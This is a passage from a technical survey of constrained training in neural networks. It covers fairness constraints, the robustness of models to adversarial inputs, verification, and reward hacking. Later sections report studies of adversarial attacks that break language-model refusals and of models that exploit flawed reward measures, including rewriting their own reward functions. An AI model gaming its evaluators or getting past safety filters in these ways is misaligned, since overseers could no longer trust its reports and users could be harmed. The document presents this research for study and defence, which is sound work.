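A classifier can satisfy a fairness constraint on one attribute by becoming less fair on another. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate for women and a 5% error rate for men, regardless of age. One way to equalize the sexes is to raise the error rate for older men to 15%. If all the groups are the same size, both sexes now have an average error rate of 10%, but the rate for older people has risen from 7.5% to 12.5%, while the rate for younger people is still 7.5%.

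In their most successful X-ray experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues reduced the AUC gap between men and women for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016 by penalizing the difference in average loss, but differences between age groups grew. The face-recognition network trained to separate women's faces more widely was less accurate on a second dataset that labels faces by race. Its accuracy fell by 4.6 points for Asian faces and 2.6 for Indian faces, which widened the gap between the most and least accurately recognized groups from 4.5 to 6.5 points.

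They suggest that overparameterized networks are especially prone to this because their flexible decision boundaries can shift for one subgroup at a time. That is plausible, but they did not compare networks of different sizes to test it. The age result also depends on dividing a very small test set into even smaller groups. A developer can add a constraint for each age group, or for each combination of age and sex, but each constraint is then based on fewer examples.

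### Why interpolation can rule out invariance

A model interpolates when it fits every training label. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no method that interpolates can learn an invariant classifier. An invariant classifier ignores features whose connection to the label changes from place to place, such as X-ray markings specific to one hospital.

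In their model, each input is a signal plus random noise in many dimensions. The signal has a core part, which relates to the label in the same way in every environment, and a spurious part, whose strength θ depends on the environment. The training data come from two environments, and after deployment θ can be anywhere between −1 and 1. For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, a simple average of the training examples fits all the labels. But any learned classifier that fits them all by a clear margin has, with probability at least 99%, an error rate of at least one half for some θ, which is no better than guessing.

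The proof is easiest to follow when θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. With so many dimensions, a learned classifier is effectively a weighted sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). The noise in each example is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other, so the classifier gets an example right by a clear margin only if that example has enough positive weight. Each example from the first environment adds some of the spurious signal to the classifier, and nothing in the second environment cancels it. If the core signal is sufficiently weaker than the spurious one, the classifier depends more on the spurious signal. The contributions of the two signals then cancel at some negative θ, leaving only noise.

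In this setting, the core signal defines an invariant classifier that fits all the training data. The sample doesn't contain enough information to distinguish this classifier from the many others that fit equally well, so no learning method that interpolates can reliably find it. This limits the nesting argument more severely than PARITY, where only standard training fails.

Wald and colleagues also give a method that works because it doesn't have to interpolate. It trains a separate classifier for each environment on half the data, then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining them, subject to the invariance constraint. If θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious signal and keep half of the core signal. Because the first weight is negative, the combined classifier may misclassify some examples from the first environment.

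The theorem covers linear classifiers with particular signal strengths, so it doesn't show that every interpolating network will fail. In simulations of the same setting, five existing methods for learning invariant classifiers did better than ordinary training in low dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five began to interpolate, and their advantage disappeared.

### Measuring memorization instead of capacity

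More recent bounds replace VC dimension with mutual information, which measures how much information the trained model contains about its training data, so a large network can have a small sampling gap if it memorizes little.

Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, apply this to demographic parity. Let p₀ and p₁ be the proportions of the population in two groups, and let κ be a bound on the mutual information between the model and the group labels and features of its n training examples. The expected difference between the parity gap in training and the true parity gap is at most

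(1/p₀ + 1/p₁)·√((κ + log 2)/(2n))

With 10,000 examples, κ = 10 and groups of equal size, this comes to about 0.09. If one group makes up 5% of the population, it rises to about 0.49, and the developer would need about 28 times as much data to bring it back to about 0.09. The formula assumes that the developer knows the true group proportions, and estimating them adds error.

More data helps only if memorization grows more slowly than the sample. If κ grows by 0.1 for every example, the bound for groups of equal size stays near 0.9, however large the sample. Demographic parity can therefore fail on new data too, even though a perfect fit doesn't make the constraint inactive.

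Each time an update reuses the same data, the information it reveals adds to κ, so 50 updates that each reveal 0.2 give κ = 10. The total must also include any use of the data to decide when to stop training or which saved model to release. Zamani and colleagues warn that publishing validation scores or results by group without counting them can invalidate the guarantee.

The amount of information a neural network's weights contain about its training data is hard to measure. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoid this problem by drawing examples in pairs and picking one of each pair at random for training. They then estimate how much information the differences in the model's fairness losses contain about which examples it trained on. The differences contain no such information if the model treats seen and unseen examples alike.

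On COMPAS, their bound closely tracked the actual difference between training and test disparities. Ordinary training and all three methods they tried for reducing disparities showed what they call fairness overfitting, particularly with small samples. In some cases, one of these methods doubled the sampling gap compared with ordinary training. They did not vary network size, so their experiments link the gap more directly to the data and the training method than to capacity.

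### When the surrogate passes and the true rate fails

Even on the training data, a model that satisfies the constraint in its training objective may not satisfy the intended one. Developers often constrain a smooth surrogate, such as the average score, instead of the approval rate. Suppose each of two groups contains four qualified applicants, and the bank approves anyone who scores above 0.5. The scores in one group are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and everyone in the other scores 0.6. Both groups average 0.6, which exactly satisfies the surrogate constraint that their average scores be equal, but the bank approves half of the first group and all of the second.

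More capacity can narrow this surrogate gap on the training data if it lets the network push every score close to 0 or 1, but it doesn't help when the surrogate measures something different from the intended constraint. When Cherepanova and colleagues applied their three penalties to the X-ray validation set, the AUC gap on that set rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. They conclude that these penalties are "bad proxies" for differences in AUC.

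Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, use the surrogate only to update the network's weights, which requires a gradient. They update the multipliers with the true rates. In the loan example, the multiplier would keep rising because approval rates differ, even though the average scores match.

They prove that a two-layer network trained this way comes close to satisfying the true constraint. One part of the error is proportional to one over the fourth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network 16 times as wide. Another part depends on the cap they place on the multipliers and doesn't shrink with width. The guarantee applies to a network chosen at random from those saved during training. The proof assumes fresh examples at every step, so it doesn't cover a wide network trained with many passes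 over the same small dataset.

### Keeping the network from fitting everything

Developers have several ways to reduce the sampling gap, but none has become standard. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues built a set of test problems from US census data, partly because the field had no widely accepted method for training deep networks under constraints (*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

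The most direct approach is to stop the network from reaching zero training loss. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, which ends training when validation performance stops improving, and flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the training loss falls below a chosen level. They then set a separate decision threshold for each group so that the share of blond people missed differed between groups by at most 10 percentage points. The table shows the test error after this adjustment.

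| Width | No penalty | MinDiff alone | MinDiff and early stopping | MinDiff and flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.92% | 6.36% | 6.37% | 6.30% |
| 19 | 6.51% | 6.54% | 5.63% | 5.25% |
| 64 | 5.76% | 6.07% | 4.70% | 4.67% |

MinDiff alone gave no improvement at any of these widths. With early stopping or flooding added, the widest network did best, so capacity was an advantage again. The comparison doesn't include early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so some of the improvement may have come simply from less overfitting.

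The results also depended on the stopping rule and the dataset. When the stopping rule included the fairness penalty as well as the ordinary loss, error at width 64 was 6.80% instead of 4.70%. On a second dataset, Waterbirds, made up of images of birds against land and water backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) worked well, but flooding did little.

### Held-out data and larger samples

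Another idea is to impose the constraint on examples that the network hasn't used to learn its task. Cherepanova and colleagues tried this with their penalties, and disparities on the test data got worse in every case. In the X-ray experiment, the average AUC gap rose from 0.047 to between 0.054 and 0.091, although these figures come from the same 234 images. The researchers suspect that the networks overfitted the held-out data as well.

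Wald and colleagues' two-stage method avoids this because its second stage adjusts only two weights. In their Waterbirds experiment, adding a fairness penalty at that stage reduced the difference in missed birds by 20% on average, regardless of how many features the classifier used. A penalty on an ordinary classifier stopped working once the classifier could interpolate. Both stages used the full training set in this experiment, so the benefit came from the small second stage, not from held-out data.

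Held-out data is still useful for a final check before release, as in the method of Chittepu and colleagues. The check is valid for a network of any size, as long as the developer doesn't keep revising the model until it passes.

Collecting more data narrows the gap between training and test results, but it can't remove a disparity that the model already shows on the training data. In the COMPAS experiments of Laakom and colleagues, increasing the sample from 250 to 2,500 people reduced one method's test disparity between men and women from 0.056 to 0.026. Another method's disparity barely changed, from 0.101 to 0.098.

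How training uses the data can matter more. When Laakom and colleagues drew half of each training batch from each sex, those two disparities at 2,500 people fell to 0.003 and 0.008. A third method's disparity fell only from 0.136 to 0.126. These disparities were measured on new data, so the drops may reflect better compliance in training as well as a smaller sampling gap.

A system can also enforce the constraint while the model is in use. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts predictions in batches and tracks the constraint across all the batches so far. This suits demographic parity, which the system can calculate from its predictions and people's group membership. The method is harder to apply to error rates, because the correct answers are usually unknown when the model predicts. The adjustment also makes one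 person's result depend on who else is in the batch.

### Wide networks that did generalize

Chen and colleagues tested their method on COMPAS with a network of 201 hidden units. They required the network to have equal recall for Black and white defendants, meaning it had to correctly identify the same share of those who reoffended in each group.

| Network | Recall gap, training | Recall gap, test | Test accuracy |
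|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.5 points | 21.1 points | 65.6% |
| Constrained, random choice between two saved networks | 0.2 points | 7.4 points | 66.0% |
| Constrained, final network only | 25.7 points | 29.3 points | 67.2% |

Choosing randomly between two networks almost equalized recall on the training data. On new data, a recall gap of 7.4 points remained, about a third of the gap without the constraint, and accuracy did not fall. The final network on its own did not meet the constraint even on the training data, because of the oscillation described earlier. All the networks were right on only about 75% of the training data, so none of them fit it perfectly and the constraint stayed active.

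Chamon and colleagues got a better result on new data with a network of 256 hidden units that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They required its predictions to stay almost the same when only the person's recorded gender changed. On test data, the share of people whose prediction did not depend on gender rose from about 96% to 99.7%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. Neither experiment varied the network's width, so they don't show whether a wider network would have done better or worse. The gender constraint compares predictions for a real person and an altered copy, but the training labels cover only the real person, so even a network that fit every label could violate the constraint.

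## Constraints that must hold against the worst input

The sampling results assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Attackers choose their inputs, so a constraint that has to withstand them must hold at every input in some set. For an image classifier, the set usually contains every image within some distance r of a given image x:

max violation(x′) ≤ 0, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

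A model that meets this condition is robust at x. Because a maximum has replaced the average, a single failing input breaks the constraint, even one that would never occur in ordinary use. (The rules for almost every input, described earlier, ignore failures that have probability zero.)

Suppose a filter catches all but one in a million rewordings of a dangerous request. Its average failure rate of 0.0001% would satisfy most limits on that average. But someone who submits a million random rewordings has about a 63% chance of getting one through, and someone who can use the filter's scores to guide the search may need far fewer attempts.

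### Why a smooth fit takes many parameters

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 outputs +1 at some input, its output stays positive for every input less than 1 away. With a constant of 32, the output is guaranteed to stay positive only within a distance of about 0.03.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose there are n training examples with d numbers in each input, and the model class has p parameters. If a model fits the training labels more closely than their noise level, its Lipschitz constant is very likely to be at least about

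√(nd/p)

ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise. With a million examples and d = 1,000, nd is a billion. A model with a million parameters then has a slope of at least about 32 somewhere, and only at about a billion parameters does the bound fall to 1. Fitting the labels with no regard for smoothness takes only about n parameters, so smoothness multiplies the requirement by d.

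The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that keeps any gently sloping function close to its average on nearly all inputs. For suitably scaled Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, the probability that a function with steepest slope L differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2L²)). If the labels are +1 and −1, the average is at least 1 away from one of them. With d = 1,000 and L = 1, the function produces that label with probability at most 2·exp(−500). With L = 32, the bound is about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

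So a fixed function fits n random labels with probability at most roughly exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit by chance, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above. The parameter count matters because it limits how many different functions the class contains, so the law is about expressiveness.

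### What the law assumes

The law applies only when the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small class of functions might contain a smooth one that fits the data perfectly, so the law is not a reason to use a large network for a simple rule with clean labels. The law also doesn't apply if training stops when the error reaches the noise level. Finally, it requires that the parameters not be extremely large and that the outputs change smoothly with them.

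The size of the requirement depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops this assumption for bounded inputs, but Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives the resulting bound as about √(n/p), with no factor of d. In the example, that bound falls to 1 at a million parameters. Peter also covers distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, where the bound for large models is about n√d/p. In the example, this bound reaches 1 at 32 million parameters instead of a billion.

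The constants also weaken the guarantee. Peter's version of the original law divides √(nd/p) by 512 and by a further factor of about 2 or more, so for a million parameters it guarantees a slope of only about 0.03, which almost any useful network exceeds. In this example, the guarantee exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 1,000 parameters. The true constants may be much better, but the figures of 32 and 1 describe how the bound scales and are not predictions for a particular network.

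### Necessary, but not sufficient

Bubeck and Sellke also describe a smooth model that fits every label with n(d + 1) parameters, close to their lower bound. It stores all the training inputs and labels and places a smooth bump of the right height around each input. In the example this takes 1.001 billion parameters. The model outputs zero for any input farther than 1 from every training input. When the data is spread over a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all new inputs are that far away, so the model does not generalize.

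Peter cites work showing that random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network, stay fragile in one setting however many parameters they have. Another kind of model in the same work becomes robust once its parameter count p reaches about nd. Capacity therefore permits a smooth fit, but whether training finds one depends on the architecture and the training method.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack rose sharply from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law suggests that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and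 Sellke call the comparison highly speculative because it depends on guessing the effective dimension and treating the MNIST error rate as label noise.

### Language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether size helps in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, as classifiers. Both families did four tasks: detecting spam, judging film reviews, judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness. The Pythia models also compared two passwords and compared the lengths of two words. The researchers attacked the models by adding a short string of text to the input, chosen at random or by search. They counted only the originally correct answers that became wrong, so mistakes a model made without an attack were excluded.

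Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, going from 124 million parameters to 6.7 billion raised the attack's success rate, and size made no difference on word length. Among the Qwen2.5 models, size seemed to help with film reviews and harmlessness but not with spam.

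The pattern was clearer for Qwen2.5 chatbots that already had safety training. Howe and colleagues asked them harmful questions and used attacks to try to overcome their refusals. With each increase in size, the chatbots resisted the attacks better. The researchers suggest that larger models learn more from each example of safety training, but the comparison can't confirm this because the chatbots' training histories are only partly public.

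Their own adversarial training experiments support the suggestion. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but more computation overall, because each round required more. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

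Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on strings added at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness when the string came a little earlier, while smaller models improved slowly or not at all. No model size was reliably robust to strings at the beginning. But when Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings and then tested them on strings found by search, the small models benefited more than the large ones.

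Attackers had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied, in the sense that when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. Larger models did take more computation to attack, and Howe and colleagues expect that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That projection goes well beyond their data, which stop at 11.6 billion parameters for adversarial training.

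If even 2% of attacks succeed, the model violates a constraint that covers every input. Adversarial training lowers the success rate of the attacks that the developer can find, but these may not include the worst one, so their failure doesn't prove that the model is robust.

Scale may also create new weaknesses. Howe and colleagues cite work in which attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behavior often work better against larger models with longer context windows. They note that nobody has established whether the number of examples or the length of the window is the cause.

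### A clearer trend in vision models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a steadier relationship between size and robustness. They tested 36 image classifiers on photographs altered with color changes, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects and other distortions. The average attack success rate fell by about 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

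The models also differed in architecture, training objective, and amount of training data, which ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Larger models tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the amount of data in the fit, the drop was still 12.5 points, so data quantity explains little of the trend. The fit doesn't adjust for data quality or architecture.

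Those factors seem to matter a lot. By the size trend alone, the largest DINOv2 model, with 1.14 billion parameters, should have an attack success rate of about 20%, but its rate was 10.3%, the lowest in the study. Its developers trained it on 142 million carefully selected images, less than 1% of the number used for some competitors that did almost as well. Robustness also improved with size across the four DINOv2 models, which offer a cleaner comparison because they share a dataset and a training objective.

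In another test, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, one of the smallest models, on images with geometric patterns. The model had done badly against those patterns before, but it came close to human performance after fine-tuning, with the same number of parameters. The robustness carried over to patterns with other shapes but not to patterns with other colors.

The study also measures something closer to an average than to a worst case. Most of its distortions are fixed in advance or random, and its headline figure averages over six kinds of distortion. Howe and colleagues instead searched for a damaging string for each input separately. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a large model could handle typical distortions much better than a small one and still fail on some nearby input.

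### Proving that no attack exists

To show that a model is robust, a developer needs a proof covering every input in the set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the running time of known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of units. Verifiers therefore start with a relaxation (unrelated to the Lagrangian relaxation used in training) that replaces the network's true range of outputs with a larger range that is easier to calculate. If the larger range obeys the limit, so does the network.

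The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation, calculates a lowest and highest value for each unit in turn. Consider two tiny networks:

- Network A computes 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).
- Network B computes ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

Both networks compute the same function, which is 1 for x below 0, falls to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Suppose the output is a risk score that must never exceed 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. Both networks satisfy this limit because their outputs never exceed 1.

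| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Next quantity | ReLU(x − 1): 0 to 1 | 1 − ReLU(x): −1 to 1 |
| Output | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The intervals prove that B is safe but not that A is. The upper limit of 2 for A combines the value of ReLU(x) at x = 0 with the value of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2. No single input produces both values, but the intervals don't record that the two units share an input.

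Tighter relaxations account for this. Over the whole range, ReLU(x − 1) never exceeds x/2, so A's output is at most 1 − x + x/2 = 1 − x/2, which is never above 1. This proves the limit. A verifier can also split the range. Interval bounds put A's output between 0 and 1 for x from 0 to 1, and between −1 and 1 for x from 1 to 2, so both parts pass. But each split on whether an uncertain unit is active can double the number of cases, so 40 such units could require about a trillion.

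The looseness usually gets worse with depth. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some intermediate steps of a tighter method. In two-layer networks, this made no difference beyond rounding. In four-layer networks, the final bounds changed by about 2.5 to 5.6, and in a six-layer network of the same width, they changed by 750 to 792. A deeper network may therefore be more expressive but much harder to verify.

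### Networks that intervals can and can't certify

One way around this, suggested by networks A and B, is to look for another network that computes nearly the same function but gives tight intervals. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that such a network always exists. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box of inputs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to many other kinds of units.

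Here, capacity helps with proving a constraint as well as with fitting a function. But Baader and colleagues give no useful upper bound on the network size needed, and no way to train the network. Their construction builds the function from bumps on a fine grid. With only 10 grid points per pixel, a 784-pixel MNIST image would need a grid of 10⁷⁸⁴ points.

Interval bounds also have a limit that no amount of capacity removes. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. The points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. Its output must then be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is exactly zero at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network with this property, the interval bounds include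 zero for some range strictly inside −1 to 1, so they can't prove that the network is robust on that range even though it is.

The two theorems are compatible. Baader and colleagues' theorem guarantees that for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.99, some network can be certified using intervals. No single network works for all these radii, so the developer has to keep switching to new networks as the radius approaches 1.

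The limit is more severe for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. They show that for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, the proof method cannot certify any such network as robust at a radius of α, however wide the network is. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are enough. A one-hidden-layer network that is robust on the same points always exists, so the obstacle is the method of proof. By the existence theorem, extra depth can overcome it.

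### The paradox of certified training

Certified training uses the relaxation to compute an upper bound on the loss over all inputs near each example, and minimizes that bound instead of the loss on the example itself. This pushes the network toward weights that are easy to verify. A tighter relaxation should work better, since its bound is closer to the true worst-case loss.

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found the opposite. They trained the same network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, then measured the share of images for which they could prove that changing every pixel by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) would not change the label. The tightness scores come from applying each relaxation to an ordinarily trained network, and a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

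| Relaxation | Tightness | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimizer a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse. hBox is strictly tighter than intervals, so its lower score must come from the training. They attribute the problem to some of the tighter bounds jumping suddenly as the weights change, where the gradient carries no information about what lies beyond the jump, and to others responding to small weight changes in complicated ways. Intervals have neither problem. As with PARITY, a better solution exists but gradient training doesn't find it.

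*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the training objective to make tight relaxations usable, but intervals are still central to all recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Many of these methods shrink the intervals during training because the full intervals constrain the network too heavily. The smaller intervals no longer cover every nearby input, so the developer needs a separate, valid proof after training.

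Certified networks have also been less accurate than ordinary ones. Mirman and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified over 95% of the images correctly. A network that is easy to verify cannot learn some of the functions that an ordinary network of the same size can.

### How large a network can be verified

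*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks that verification tools had to analyze in this annual competition. The list gives an idea of the network sizes that current tools attempt, but not of the sizes for which they found proofs.

| Network | Parameters | Input dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |
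| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with 67 million parameters may be manageable if only two inputs can vary, and some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel. Transformers are harder because their attention layers combine values in more complicated ways than ReLUs do. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the task is to prove that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the classification.

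Proofs exist for networks with millions of parameters and, for some problems, larger ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed one for the larger CIFAR-100 classifier by splitting the network's weights between two graphics processors. *Veriphi* (2026) reports results for a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans aircraft-parts logistics. The verifier proved the model robust to changes of up to 5% on 4 of 10 sampled problems, in an average of 2.6 seconds each. The model may or may not be robust on the other six, because an incomplete verifier can fail to prove something true.

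Each of these proofs also covers only a small region around one input, so verifying a classifier at 100 images leaves images outside those regions unchecked. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations, which can change the answer very close to a limit.

The sentence classifiers come closest to chatbot safety. One has to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, a language model turns the sentence and many rewordings of it into lists of numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box containing them all. The verifier must prove that the small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It doesn't analyze the language model, so a new rewording could land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

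## Why more expressive models can meet the wording and miss the intent

A verifier can prove that a network keeps a score within a limit, but the proof is only as useful as the score. A program or a learned model computes the score, and the limit on it is the measured constraint. The intended constraint is the limit on what the developer cares about, such as harm to users, which nobody can compute directly. The specification gap is the difference between these two constraints. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a model exploits this gap by scoring well in a way its designers did not want.

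### Four policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a chatbot is a policy for choosing replies. Suppose a developer wants harm to be at most 1, and training finds the policy with the highest reward among those whose measured harm is at most 1.

| Policy | Reward | Measured harm | Intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| P3 | 6 | 0.8 | 4 |
| P4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

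If the class contains only P1 and P2, training picks P1, because P2 exceeds the measured limit. If we add P3, training picks P3, which meets the measured limit but causes four times as much harm as the developer would accept. If we also add P4, training picks P4, and the harm the developer meant to limit falls to 0.6.

As the class grows, the reward of the chosen policy rises from 2 to 6 to 7, and by the nesting argument it cannot fall. Intended harm goes from 0.5 to 4 to 0.6, so enlarging the class can raise or lower it.

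P1 is still in the class after we add P3, but training selects P3 because it has a higher reward and appears to comply. Even a perfect optimizer would pick P3 here, whereas with PARITY a better training method might have found the right function.

The duality theorems bound only measured violations. To bound intended harm as well, the developer would have to add the largest amount by which intended harm exceeds measured harm for any policy in the class. That amount is zero for P1 and P2. Adding P3 raises it to 3.2, and adding P4 does not change it. Enlarging the class can never reduce this amount, so extra capacity can shrink the theorems' error term while widening the specification gap.

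### Does expressiveness favor policies like P3?

The argument that more expressive models can meet a safety constraint's wording and miss its intent has three premises: every measure of harm has errors, a more expressive model class contains more policies that exploit those errors, and optimization selects those policies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, adding that policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training, which can preserve an evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them.

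Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to compression. A simple score has to summarize many human concerns, so it gives the same value to very different behavior. For example, a flawed checker might give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

Measures of harm have errors, but some errors do no damage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms. If it counts only the attic, however, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

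A larger class that contains a smaller one includes all of its exploits, and probably more. But it also includes more policies like P4, and a richer model may be better at representing what the developer meant. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests on their programs. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The paper attributes this to their skill at inferring the purpose behind the tests. Even the strongest models had some gap between their visible and hidden test scores. The study ranked models by their scores on a general knowledge exam, so it is evidence about capability and only indirectly about expressiveness.

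Optimization favors an exploit only if the exploit earns more reward than honest work. P3 earns four more points of reward than P1, but less than P4. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this by training small language models on tasks that they could either solve or cheat on. On easier tasks, one model kept solving them honestly, while another, which solved fewer, went back to cheating. When the researchers capped the number of correct solutions that counted toward each update, both models returned to cheating, sooner under a tighter cap. So a more capable model may cheat less on tasks it can solve, but this gives little reassurance about tasks beyond its ability.

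Critics also object that a model able to exploit an error may not be disposed to do so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures ability and disposition separately. It finds that instruction tuning seems to make models better at predicting what an evaluator will accept, while safety behavior can partly suppress exploitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks learned to rewrite their own reward functions, though they did so less than 1% of the time. The review concludes that the main uncertainty is whether models would do such things under natural conditions.

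This objection is stronger for a finished model than for one still in training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent, so if a model tries an exploit even occasionally and earns a high reward, training can turn the ability to exploit into a tendency to do it.

### When a measure is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, meaning a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if some policy in the set has a strictly higher expected reward than another under one function and a strictly lower expected reward under the other function. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable. The definition also covers harm scores if we count harm as negative reward.

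A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. Two functions are equivalent if they rank the whole set identically. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is:

In any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, then two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on those policies must be equivalent on them.

The environment must have finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions and every state reachable. An open set of policies includes, around each of its policies, every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, contains such a set. Over all stochastic policies, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial true reward is therefore hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The paper's abstract states more loosely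 that one of the two functions must be constant to rule out hacking, which omits the case where the functions are equivalent.

The problem remains even among policies that score close to the best possible, and among nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still have volume.

The cleaning robot shows how a richer class of policies can make a proxy hackable. When the robot can only choose among eight fixed sets of rooms to clean, the proxy reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Suppose the robot can also choose at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, it earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the proxy is now hackable.

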